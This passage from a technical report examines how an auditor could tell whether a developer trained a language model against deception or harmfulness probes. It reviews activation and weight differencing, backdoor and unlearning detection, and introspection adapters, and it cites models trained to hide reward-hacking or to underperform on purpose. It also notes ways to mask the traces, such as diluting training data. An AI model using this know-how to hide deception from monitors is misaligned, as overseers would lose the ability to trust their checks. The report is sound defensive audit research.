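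The reference should ideally be a model that never learned from any of the candidates. Similarly, an auditor looking for a probe's influence needs a checkpoint from before the developer started using the probe. Subtracting a later one would cancel part of the trace.

### Reading activation differences as words

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning without using any of the fine-tuning data. Their method has four steps:

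1. Run 10,000 ordinary web texts through both models.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the earlier model's activations from the later model's for each of the first five tokens, and average each difference over all the texts.
3. Turn the average differences into words. One way is to treat a difference as if it were the model's final activation and see which tokens it makes likely. Another is to insert it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a token, and see which token comes out.
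4. Add a multiple of each difference to the later model's activations while it answers everyday prompts, and read what it writes.

Averaging mostly cancels changes that vary from text to text and leaves those that training made across all texts. In a Gemma model that had learned false facts about baking, the most likely tokens included "Culinary". A Qwen model had learned a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its output included "a cozy cat coffee".

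They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six on harmful advice, six to play a word-guessing game, and one to express a love of cats. An AI agent received the words and the altered answers, and could send five prompts to the earlier and later models. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with 50 prompts. The first agent also got most of the details right for 30 percent of the models, compared with 1 percent for the chat-only agent. All 33 models had some unusual fine-tuning to find, so these figures are hit rates, and the test did not measure false positives on models without any.

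Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the component of the later model's activations along the average difference between the two models and replaced it with the earlier model's value. In all three models they tried, the loss on the fine-tuning documents rose. In two of the three, the loss on ordinary web text fell, so the model had been representing the fine-tuning subject on unrelated text, where it made predictions worse.

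Training against a frozen probe can also shift activations for honest and deceptive texts alike, so the average difference in activations between checkpoints might reveal it. This would only work if the shift also appeared on unrelated web text. A developer might prevent that by also penalizing changes on ordinary requests, as the Zurich and Tübingen researchers did.

### Following the largest changes in the weights

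A behavior that appears only on rare inputs may leave little trace in an average over web texts. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, therefore begin with the weights themselves. They subtract each earlier weight matrix from the later one and break the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = W_later − W_earlier = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

When an input resembles the direction vᵢ, the corresponding part changes the activations along the direction uᵢ, and σᵢ measures how strongly it does so. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions uᵢ from each of the two matrices in every layer that write directly to the activations, which gives 40 directions per layer.

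They then run ordinary chats through the later model and record, for each direction, the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any token's activations. If a new input's similarity to any direction falls outside that direction's range, the method raises an alarm and expands the range to include the new value.

This design limits false alarms. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the newest of *n* inputs has about a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1 percent takes about 256,000 inputs. The real rate is probably lower, since one unusual input can set records in many directions.

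Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when a prompt contains a secret trigger. They also tested models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. The rates below cover both the prompt and the model's response:

| Later model | Relevant inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added by training a small add-on to the weights, five types | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
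| Backdoors added by training all the weights, three types | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor added by tampering with RL from human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking knowledge | 36% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 95% | 0.90% |

The 67 percent comes from one model whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think these words were common enough in the ordinary chats to widen the normal range. They got much better results with different triggers. An auditor could have the same problem if the chats used to set the normal range already contained the behavior the auditor wanted to find.

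The last two models are the most relevant to an auditor interested in probes, because their developers trained them by changing their activations on particular kinds of text, and a probe penalty also acts on activations. The method flagged 95 percent of relevant inputs for one model and only 36 percent for the other, although the main purpose of both training runs was to change activations. A probe penalty added to a long training run could easily be harder to find.

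Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to ordinary chat models, running a million chats through versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. GPT-5.1 described each direction based on the ten chats that scored highest on it and the ten that scored lowest. It linked 26 of Qwen's directions to emojis, compared with one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. Qwen did use emojis more often than the other two. On 50 suitable prompts, it used them in half of its answers, while OLMo used them in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent.

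But the number of directions for a topic didn't track how much of the training data covered it. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and between 1.7 and 3.7 percent of it was political, yet none of the descriptions linked a direction to politics. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1 percent and produced three directions. A missing direction is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't train on something. The method also can't describe a behavior that never occurs in the chats, so an auditor looking for hidden deception would have to include chats in which the model might lie.

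### Getting the model to describe its training

A model may be unable to describe a behavior it has learned. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They create many fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known change, and train a single adapter (a small set of additional weights) that gets each version to describe its own change. They then attach the adapter to a version they did not use to train it.

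In their main test, they made 4,760 versions, each trained to bring up a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the model directly what topic it was trained on and 1.38 for guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions.

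The topic adapter didn't carry over to other kinds of change. On models fine-tuned on news stories, it averaged 1.25 at recovering the headline, while an adapter trained for that task averaged 4.22. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it failed on all 100 test versions. They suggest that a model can reveal a behavior by producing some form of it, but would have to work backward through its own computation to find what triggers it.

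Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got broader results by using a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and training the adapter on many kinds of behavior. They also trained it to prefer accurate reports to invented ones. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have a concerning behavior and deny it. An AI agent allowed ten guesses per model found the behavior 59 percent of the time with the adapter, 53 percent with the next best tool, and 44 percent with the best tool that reads a model's internals.

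Another of their tests is closer to the probe problem. Researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model (an automated grader used in RL) and to conceal this. With the adapter attached, the model reported 16 of 52 such behaviors, compared with two without it. It never reported that its aim was to get a high score from the reward model. A probe used in training is also an automated grader, so an adapter might reveal habits that a model learned from the probe without revealing that there was a probe.

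False alarms are a serious problem. Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapters often attribute behaviors from their own training set to models that don't have them. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed mentioned underperformance in 33.0 percent of responses, while similar models without this behavior did so in 15.8 percent. A single such response therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2, and collecting more responses from one model may not help much if the same false report keeps recurring.

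An auditor could train an adapter to report whether a model was trained against probes. That would require many models trained against different probes and many comparable models trained without them. Even then, the adapter might work only for the kind of training in its examples, as Goel and colleagues found with topics and news.

### Traces of unlearning

Unlearning may be a closer parallel to training against interpretability tools than fine-tuning on a topic is, because its purpose is to make something harder to find. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simple classifier could tell from a model's outputs whether the model had undergone unlearning. The classifier was over 90 percent accurate even on prompts unrelated to the removed knowledge, and larger models were easier to identify.

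The researchers also found traces in the activations. A poster by Chen and colleagues shows that these traces sometimes appeared in an earlier layer when there was little sign of them in the final layer. A classifier trained to detect one unlearning method from activations also worked on models it hadn't been trained on. If a classifier for training against probes also worked on new models, an auditor could train it on public models and use it on a developer's model.

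However, the classifiers learned to distinguish unlearned models from the originals, so without clean controls they might partly be detecting fine-tuning of any kind.

Deepak, Mou and colleagues point out in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that someone may be able to infer what a developer removed from a model even when the model no longer reveals any of it. By analogy, if a deception probe fails, an auditor shouldn't assume that there is nothing else to find.

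### What a probe penalty might leave in the weights

A probe penalty has no subject matter like baking or emojis, but it does have a direction. Suppose one of the model's matrices W adds Wa to the activations that the probe reads, where *a* is the matrix's input. The gradient of the penalty λz with respect to W, through this direct path, is λwaᵀ, where *w* is the probe's weights. A training step of size η therefore changes the matrix by

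ΔW = −ηλwaᵀ

The input *a* varies across examples, but *w* stays the same if the probe is frozen, so the total change over many steps still has *w* as its only output direction. If nothing else had changed the matrix, Zhong and Raghunathan's method would recover the probe's direction.

This pattern would be less clear in real training. The penalty also changes earlier layers indirectly, and those changes needn't point along *w*. Widely used optimizers scale the step for each weight separately, which can turn the update away from *w*. The other terms in the loss also change the weights, probably by much more.

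An auditor who has the probe could still look for its direction without requiring it to be among the 20 strongest. The share of a matrix's total change that lies along *w* is

share(w) = ‖wᵀΔW‖² / (‖w‖² ‖ΔW‖²)

where ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squares of all its entries. With 4,096 activations per layer, the average share for a random direction is 1/4,096, or about 0.024 percent. A share of 1 percent would be 41 times as large, yet might not stand out among the strongest directions. As with shifts in activations, a fairer comparison than random directions is with held-out deception probes and with a clean control. Since a developer can write equivalent weights in different forms, the auditor should prefer quantities that don't depend on the form.

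This reasoning applies only when gradients pass through the probe. If the probe's output is used only as a reward, a preference label or a filter, any trace has to come from the text the model learned to produce. Training on text can leave internal traces. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) studies models that route each token to a few of many subnetworks, and reports that distillation passes on the teacher's routing patterns along with its answers. But a human grader might have chosen the same text, so such a trace may not show that a probe was used.

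### When the trace is weak or mixed with other training

Minder and colleagues tested how well the traces survive more varied training. They fine-tuned three models, each on 40,000 documents containing false facts, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the traces substantially. With 40,000, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for identifying the broad subject. With 80,000, the text from the fourth step of the method was close to what the researchers would expect without any trace.

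Some of the decline in the traces came from weaker learning. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding the first 4,000 ordinary documents to the training data reduced the traces to the baseline, but the model also learned less of the false information. This trade-off was much smaller in the other two models, so diluting the training data can hide its subject without doing much to stop the model from learning it.

Broad fine-tuning of the kind used to make chat models left minimal or no detectable traces. A developer's post-training is much closer to that than to fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about cake, and a small probe penalty would be only one part of it. The 91 percent success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an auditor would detect such a penalty.

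The strength of the penalty matters as well as the mixture. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, studied image models, some of which learned from a loss of the form

L = (1 − λ)L_labels + λL_teacher

where λ sets how much the student copies its teacher instead of learning from the correct labels. With 100 synthetic images, their best method identified the teacher of 89 percent of students on a small image dataset, with four candidates to choose from, and of 79 percent on a larger one with three. When λ was below 0.5, though, a student's outputs could be no closer to its teacher's than to those of an independently trained model, and the method failed.

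The cutoff of 0.5 doesn't apply to probes, because a probe's score and a teacher's outputs are on different scales. Shi and colleagues also had no earlier version of the student. Rawat and colleagues benefited from having a reference model, so an auditor with both checkpoints might detect a weaker influence.

Minder and colleagues repeated their comparison using the original base model as the earlier checkpoint, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the later narrow fine-tuning. The agent did about as well as before. A developer that used a probe heavily in a short final stage of training might therefore leave a readable trace even if the auditor had only the base and final models. A weak penalty spread over all of post-training would be harder to find this way.

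Intermediate checkpoints would help most if the penalty was applied in a short stage, since the auditor could compare the models just before and after it. If the penalty was spread over the whole run, each interval would contain the same mixture of influences, but the auditor could still check whether the probe's average score on a fixed set of texts kept falling. Changes during training aren't independent, so the chance of 20 falls in a row can't be calculated as if they were, which would give about one in a million for changes equally likely to be up or down. A model that was steadily becoming more honest for other reasons could also produce the same pattern.

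## Innocent changes that look like anti-probe training

Every sign discussed so far, from failing probes to shifted activations, can also appear in a model that nobody trained against a probe. An auditor can easily rule out some innocent causes, such as a software change, which should affect the old model as well as the new one. Safety training is much harder to rule out because it is meant to change how the model handles the same things a harmfulness or deception probe detects.

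### How far probes drift in ordinary updates

Duan fitted probes for four properties on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them after twelve kinds of routine update. Some of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory to run. The others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

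| Update | Tests | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 240 | 54% | 14% |

An auditor can therefore mostly discount quantization as an explanation for a failed probe, but not fine-tuning. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 refusal examples lowered the performance of ordinary probes by 8.1 points, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

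How often an update degrades a probe also depends on the property the probe detects. Across all of Duan's updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 percent of tests of probes for personal information, 36 percent for harmful requests and 8 percent for refusal. The low refusal figure doesn't contradict Du and colleagues' finding that chat training changed the refusal direction, because Duan's "refusal" probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar, rather than detecting refusal itself. A matching name is therefore not enough reason for an auditor to apply one probe's drift figure to another.

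None of the four probes detects deception, and they all read the prompt. In a smaller check of 12 cases, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes reading the model's response and by 0.030 for probes reading the prompt. Deception probes usually read responses, so they may drift more than the probes in the table.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied 16 public model updates, such as the step from a base model to its chat version. They set the threshold of a harmful-request probe to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts in the old model, then applied the probe unchanged to the new one. The probe's AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. But the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight of the updates, and in the chat version of Mistral-7B it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent.

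The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct moved the scores the other way. The share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8 to 36.5 percent, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. This looks just like the common shift that *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found after training against a frozen probe, though nothing suggests that the developer used one. The update also changed how the model encodes token positions and how much of the preceding text it can use, which may explain part of the shift.

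Differences between the probes may explain why Duan saw AUROC fall more often than Shire and Kim did. Duan tested six fixed layers and fitted each probe on at most 700 examples. Shire and Kim used 3,200 examples and chose the best layer for each model. At other layers, they too saw AUROC fall, by up to 0.11. An auditor therefore needs to measure drift with the same kind of probe the audit uses.

Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes from the average and standard deviation of the scores on harmless prompts. Using both gave the change in the share of prompts flagged to within a factor of 1.5 in 90 percent of 63 tests, compared with 73 percent using the average alone. An auditor could remove much of the ordinary drift by re-centering and rescaling each probe's scores, but this would also erase the common shift that a breach might leave.

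Being able to repair a probe easily doesn't show that the change that broke it was innocent. Duan used unlabeled text to learn a mapping from the new model's activations back to the old model's, and it repaired all 111 probes in the test that needed repair. A similar mapping might also undo a rotation caused by training against a probe.

### Safety training, reinforcement learning and distillation

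Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves, on one dataset of general instructions and two of safety examples. After 100 steps on the general data, the probe flagged at most 1.4 times as many harmless prompts as intended at any layer. After 100 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the safety datasets, it flagged up to 10.5 times as many.

Safety training also moved activations more along the probe's own direction than general fine-tuning did. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.012 with the probe. The average shift had a cosine of no more than 0.003 after general fine-tuning, but 0.035 to 0.059 after safety fine-tuning. An auditor who relied on the comparison with unrelated directions that Tsatsos used for distillation could therefore mistake ordinary safety training for training against the probe.

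In this case, the direction of the shift helps distinguish safety training, which raised the probe's scores, from training against a probe, which lowers them. But honesty training could plausibly lower a deception probe's scores on every text, so the auditor would still need to compare the developer's probe with held-out ones.

Results for RL are mixed, so an auditor can't assume that it leaves probes unaffected. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that probe AUROC changed by at most 0.002 in a few models trained by RL alone. In two of the updates that Shire and Kim studied, the developer added a final RL stage, and the share of harmless prompts flagged changed by factors of only 1.06 and 0.91. But in the coding run that Ravulapalli and Chadha studied, a frozen probe became much less accurate.

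In Tsatsos's study, distillation left AUROC nearly unchanged but raised the probes' false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The base models' probes gave false alarms on 29 to 42 percent of these prompts when applied to the base models, and on 38 to 68 percent when applied to the distilled models.

The gap between frozen and fresh probes can also widen because the fresh ones improve. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, an October 2026 study of small image models, compared how well fixed random directions and a regression refitted at each checkpoint predicted which images would be hard for the finished model. During training on image classification, the refitted regression's squared correlation with difficulty rose from 0.011 to 0.189, while the average for the fixed directions stayed near 0.002. Because those directions were random, the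 study doesn't show a stored probe failing, but it is still a reason for auditors to report both scores as well as the gap.

### When the behavior has disappeared

If training made a model honest, the auditor may find very few lies to test a probe on. With five lies and a thousand honest answers, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.09, so a probe could appear to fail by chance.

However, a few examples may be enough to fit a fresh probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) fitted probes for spam and dishonesty using one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negative examples, instead of an equally small number, raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average. Doubling the positive examples with variants written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Using variants to multiply the positive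 examples by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the synthetic text. Tyagi and Heimersheim had plenty of real examples for testing, but an auditor of an honest model wouldn't have them.

The auditor could instead instruct the model to lie. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a critique of deception probes, warns that the probe may then detect the instruction rather than the lie. Using lies collected from other models avoids this problem, but the audited model may process those lies differently from its own.

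None of this shows whether the model stopped lying or started hiding its lies. To find out, the auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on a probe, such as the model's score on the honesty benchmark MASK. If the model lies as often as before, something other than increased honesty must explain why the probe no longer detects lies.

### Software changes and a disputed replication

One stored probe seemed to fail only because the software had changed. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) describes a probe that reads the first few tokens of an answer and stops the model if they look like the start of a harmful response. On Mistral-7B, the probe had reportedly caught 82 percent of 40 attacks. When Mitra reran the stored probe on the same model weights, it caught 12 percent, while a refitted one caught 80 percent. These results would look like clear evasion to an auditor who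 was comparing an old model with a new one.

Mitra blamed newer library versions without working out how they caused the failure. The evidence for this explanation is weak:

- One appendix lists version 5.5.4 of the Transformers library as the new software, while another lists the same version as the original.
- On five of the seven models tested, the refitted probe pointed in exactly the same direction as the stored one. On Mistral-7B, their cosine at the original layer was only 0.21, which suggests that the stored probe came from different data or settings.
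- The refitted probe that caught 80 percent used layer 1, while the stored one used layer 11, so the two weren't directly comparable.

In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code left the paper's empirical results unsupported, including those for this probe. The apparent fall may therefore not have happened, and if it did, its cause is unknown.

Other evidence suggests that small numerical differences rarely matter this much. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral-7B weights on two types of GPU. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, but the share of harmless prompts flagged changed by less than 0.3 percent of its value at every layer. Quantization changes the numbers far more, but Duan found that probes usually still worked afterward.

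A change in the text format is a more likely cause. In three of the updates that Shire and Kim studied, the prompt format changed along with the weights, for instance because the new version added a default system message. After these updates, the probe flagged 2.4 to 10.4 times as many of the harmless prompts in a separate test set as before. In four others, where the format stayed the same and the developer only added later stages of post-training, the factor was between 1.0 and 1.14. Shire and Kim can't separate the effect of the format from that of the weights, but an auditor with both models often can, by giving them identical tokens. This also removes differences in length, which matter because *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that probes fitted on short texts can fail on long ones even when the model hasn't changed.

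Before testing a new model, the auditor should also run every stored probe on the old model with the current software. If a probe's score on the old model has changed, the new model's training did not cause that change.

### Building clean controls

For causes that these checks can't rule out, the auditor needs clean controls that match the audited model's starting weights, data, number of steps, optimizer and prompt format. The auditor can then vary the innocent parts of the plan. With 30 runs, for example, the auditor might train:

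- ten that follow the plan with different random seeds;
- five with different but comparable data;
- five with a different learning rate;
- five that a judge rewards for honesty after reading only the text;
- five that learn partly from a clean teacher model's answers.

The text-judge runs test whether rewarding better behavior is enough to produce the sign, as it may have been in Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment. The auditor will probably learn more from varying the kind of training than from adding seeds. When Duan repeated one safety fine-tuning with three seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024, whereas Shire and Kim saw large differences between safety and general data.

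Starting the controls from the same weights also accounts for inherited signs. If an earlier developer trained the starting model against a probe, the damage will probably appear in the controls too, so the auditor won't attribute it to the later developer. But the comparison won't reveal the earlier breach. To find that, the auditor would have to repeat the comparison for the earlier model, starting from that model's base.

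The measurement adds noise. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1 percent threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. When Shire and Kim repeatedly changed which prompts set the threshold and which tested it, the measured increase for Mistral-7B ranged from about 10-fold to 33-fold. In the second part of their study, they used 5,000 prompts to set the threshold. The probes also have to work well on the starting model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets a sensible standard by keeping a probe only if its AUROC in fitting is at least 0.95, and by checking that the probes generalize before applying them to modified models.

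Choosing the right mix of controls is hard. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* points out that innocent models may differ depending on whether their fine-tuning was narrow or deep, or whether it used RL or distillation. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent models that had only general fine-tuning and 20 percent of those that had safety training. If nine in ten controls had only general fine-tuning and the rest had safety training, the overall false positive rate would be 2.9 percent. But a frontier chat model has almost certainly had safety training, so the relevant rate is 20 percent. The auditor should report a separate rate for each kind of training or use the highest one.

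### How many controls are enough

Suppose a test has a false positive rate of *p*. The chance that it raises no false alarm in *n* independent clean controls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is therefore

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when *n* is large:

| Clean controls, none flagged | Highest plausible false positive rate |
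|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

A test that raises no false alarms on 30 controls could still wrongly flag almost one in ten innocent developers. One false alarm among the 30 would raise that upper bound to about 15 percent.

These bounds hold only if the auditor settles on the test beforehand. An auditor who tries several cutoffs and keeps one that flags none of the 30 controls has guaranteed zero false alarms on them. It would be better to choose the cutoff using one group of controls and count false alarms on another.

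The auditor can also rank the audited model among the controls. If it is innocent and comparable to 30 of them, the chance that it looks more extreme than all 30 is 1 in 31, or 3.2 percent. This is lower than 9.5 percent because it averages over all the sets of controls the auditor might have trained, while the 95 percent bound allows for an unlucky set.

Measuring the size of the change could reduce the number of controls needed, but the result depends on how innocent shifts are distributed. Suppose ten controls shift by an average of −0.2 along a probe's direction, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the audited model shifts by −3. If innocent shifts follow a normal distribution, the chance of one this large is less than 1 in 100,000. That assumption is doubtful because the 16 updates that Shire and Kim studied included extreme cases. The share of harmless prompts flagged changed by less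 than a factor of two in seven of them, but rose about 15-fold in one and fell by about 95 percent in another. Ten controls can't show how rare a large shift is when ordinary updates vary this much.

Running more probes on the same few models doesn't solve the problem. If an auditor runs *m* tests on each of *k* models, and results from the same model have a correlation of ρ, the tests are worth roughly

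n = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten models, 50 tests on each and ρ = 0.5, 500 tests are worth about 20. Even Duan's 720 LoRA tests came from only six fine-tuned models, each tested with four properties, six layers and five fits of each probe. They show that drift is common, but they can't establish a false positive rate of 1 percent.

Suppose an auditor treats a model as suspicious if a frozen probe flags at most half as many harmless prompts as it did before an update. This rule marks one of the 16 public updates as suspicious, which gives a rough estimate of 6 percent, but the true rate could be as high as 26 percent. That upper limit assumes that no developer used a probe and that the updates are independent, although several share a model.

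### When each run costs millions

At $1 million per run, 30 controls would cost $30 million and 500 would cost $500 million. No auditor is likely to spend that, so most controls will have to be cheaper approximations.

Testing small models instead probably can't give the false positive rate for a large one. Duan tried to use results from one model to predict which probes would degrade most on the other. A simple table of past results achieved a rank correlation of 0.64, and more elaborate predictors reached only 0.67. A small model may therefore show which probes are fragile without showing how often they would fail on a larger one. Models of similar size also differ a lot. Shire and Kim compared six base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with their chat versions, and the share of harmless prompts flagged rose about 1.6-fold for Qwen2.5 and about 15-fold for Mistral. The models' developers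 used different data and methods, so size wasn't the only factor.

Continuation runs are more promising because they use the actual model. The auditor starts from a checkpoint saved just before the stage being tested and reruns only that stage, without a probe. If a $20 million run spent 2 percent of its budget on the final stage, each control would cost $400,000, and 30 would cost $12 million. These controls would test only the final stage, so a claim about all of training would also need controls for the earlier stages, which used most of the budget.

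Shortening these runs further could give misleading results. In Shire and Kim's safety fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF, the worst layer flagged 21 times as many harmless prompts as intended after 25 steps, but only 10.5 times as many after 100. A control that stopped at 25 steps would have overstated the innocent drift, so the auditor might have excused a real breach. Each control should therefore run the full schedule of the stage it replaces.

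As a practical compromise, an auditor could run a hundred small controls and three full-size ones. The small runs would help the auditor choose a test and see which kinds of innocent training disturb it. The full-size runs would show whether large models behave similarly. If even one full-size result fell well outside the range of the small ones, the auditor would have to stop using the small runs to estimate the false positive rate. If all three fell inside it, the estimate would still depend on the assumption that size doesn't matter much, since three clean results alone allow a rate of up to 63 percent.

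Developers already have a cheaper source of full-size models in the many experimental versions they train before a release. But those versions are clean controls only if the developer kept probes out of their training too. Otherwise, comparing the released model with them would make signs of a breach look normal. The auditor would need their training records before using them to check a claim about the released model.

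## Weighing a positive or a clean result

Clean controls let an auditor estimate how often a test flags a compliant model. To judge the developer's claim from a result, the auditor also needs to know how often the test detects a breach and how likely a breach was before the test.

### From a result to a probability

A test's sensitivity is the chance that it flags a model whose developer did use a probe signal. Together with the false positive rate, it determines the likelihood ratios of a positive result and a clean one:

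LR(positive) = sensitivity / false positive rate

LR(clean) = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false positive rate)

Bayes' rule then updates the odds that the claim is false:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

A probability *p* corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10 percent is 1 to 9.

Nobody has measured the sensitivity or false positive rate of a real test of this kind, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model was trained against interpretability tools, and the test has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent. A positive result is 0.6/0.1 = 6 times as likely if the model was trained this way than if it wasn't, so it changes the odds from 1 to 9 into 6 to 9, a probability of 40 percent. A clean result is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, times as likely, and lowers the probability to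 4.7 percent.

Counting gives the same answer. In 1,000 such audits, 100 developers broke their promise, and the test flags 60 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 that kept theirs. Only 60 of the 150 positive results are correct, so a developer with a positive result is more likely than not to have kept its promise.

The same calculation with other starting points and a better false positive rate gives:

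| Probability before the test | After a positive result, 10% false positives | After a clean result, 10% false positives | After a positive result, 1% false positives | After a clean result, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.45% | 38% | 0.41% |
| 10% | 40% | 4.7% | 87% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% | 98% | 29% |

Cutting the false positive rate makes a positive result ten times stronger as evidence but hardly affects a clean one, because the test still misses 40 percent of breaches. Raising the sensitivity to 95 percent would strengthen a clean result much more. It would then lower the probability of a breach from 10 percent to 0.6 percent, even with the higher false positive rate.

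The starting probability matters a lot, and an auditor has little to base it on. If one reader thinks 1 percent of such claims are false and another thinks 10 percent are, the same positive result should raise their estimates to 5.7 and 40 percent. It's therefore better for the auditor to report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own starting probability. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the UK Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, similarly says that experts should report how much more probable their observations are under one account than under the other, and warn that this doesn't make the first account the more likely one. Confusing the probability of the observations with the probability of the account is the prosecutor's fallacy. In the example, an innocent model has a 10 percent chance of a positive result, but with a starting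 probability of 10 percent, a model with a positive result has a 60 percent chance of being innocent.

### How strong a ratio of 6 is

The Forensic Science Regulator also provides a scale for putting ratios into words. The expert calls the observations "slightly more probable" under one account if the ratio is between 3 and 10, "more probable" if it is between 10 and 100, and "much more probable" if it is between 100 and 1,000. The assumed positive result is only in the first of these bands. The clean result halves the auditor's suspicion, but it is only 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as probable if the claim is true. That puts it in the band below, where the expert should tell the court that the observations do not help to decide between the accounts.

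A ratio of 6 also lumps marginal results together with extreme ones. Suppose the size of some shift averages 0 in clean controls and 2 in positive controls, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in both. A shift of *x* then has a likelihood ratio of

exp(2x − 2)

A cutoff of 1.28 gives a false positive rate of 10 percent and a sensitivity of 76 percent, so positive results as a group have a likelihood ratio of 7.6. The ratio for a single result depends on the size of its shift. It is 1.8 for a shift of 1.3, just over the cutoff, and 55 for a shift of 3. The auditor should therefore report the size of the shift as well as the verdict. The highest ratios are less certain because they depend on the tails of the two distributions, where there will be few controls or none.

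A test's accuracy is a poor substitute for the ratio. With equal numbers of innocent and guilty models, the assumed test is right 75 percent of the time. A test that catches 50.1 percent of breaches and flags 0.1 percent of innocent models is also right 75 percent of the time, but its positive results have a ratio of about 500. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) criticized using average accuracy to judge methods that guess whether a model was trained on a given example. They recommended reporting how many true cases a method catches at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent or lower, and found that most earlier methods did poorly by this measure.

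### Why several signs can't simply be multiplied

An audited model may show three signs: the developer's probe has lost accuracy, the deception direction has rotated, and the probe disagrees with a text judge more than it should. If each sign has a likelihood ratio of 6, multiplying them gives 216, which would raise a 10 percent suspicion to 96 percent.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent among innocent models and also among guilty ones, and these three probably aren't. If innocent fine-tuning rotates the activations away from the probe, the probe misses more lies, so it also disagrees with the judge more often. In the extreme case, the same 10 percent of innocent models and the same 60 percent of guilty ones show all three signs. The second and third signs then add no evidence, and the combined ratio is still 6.

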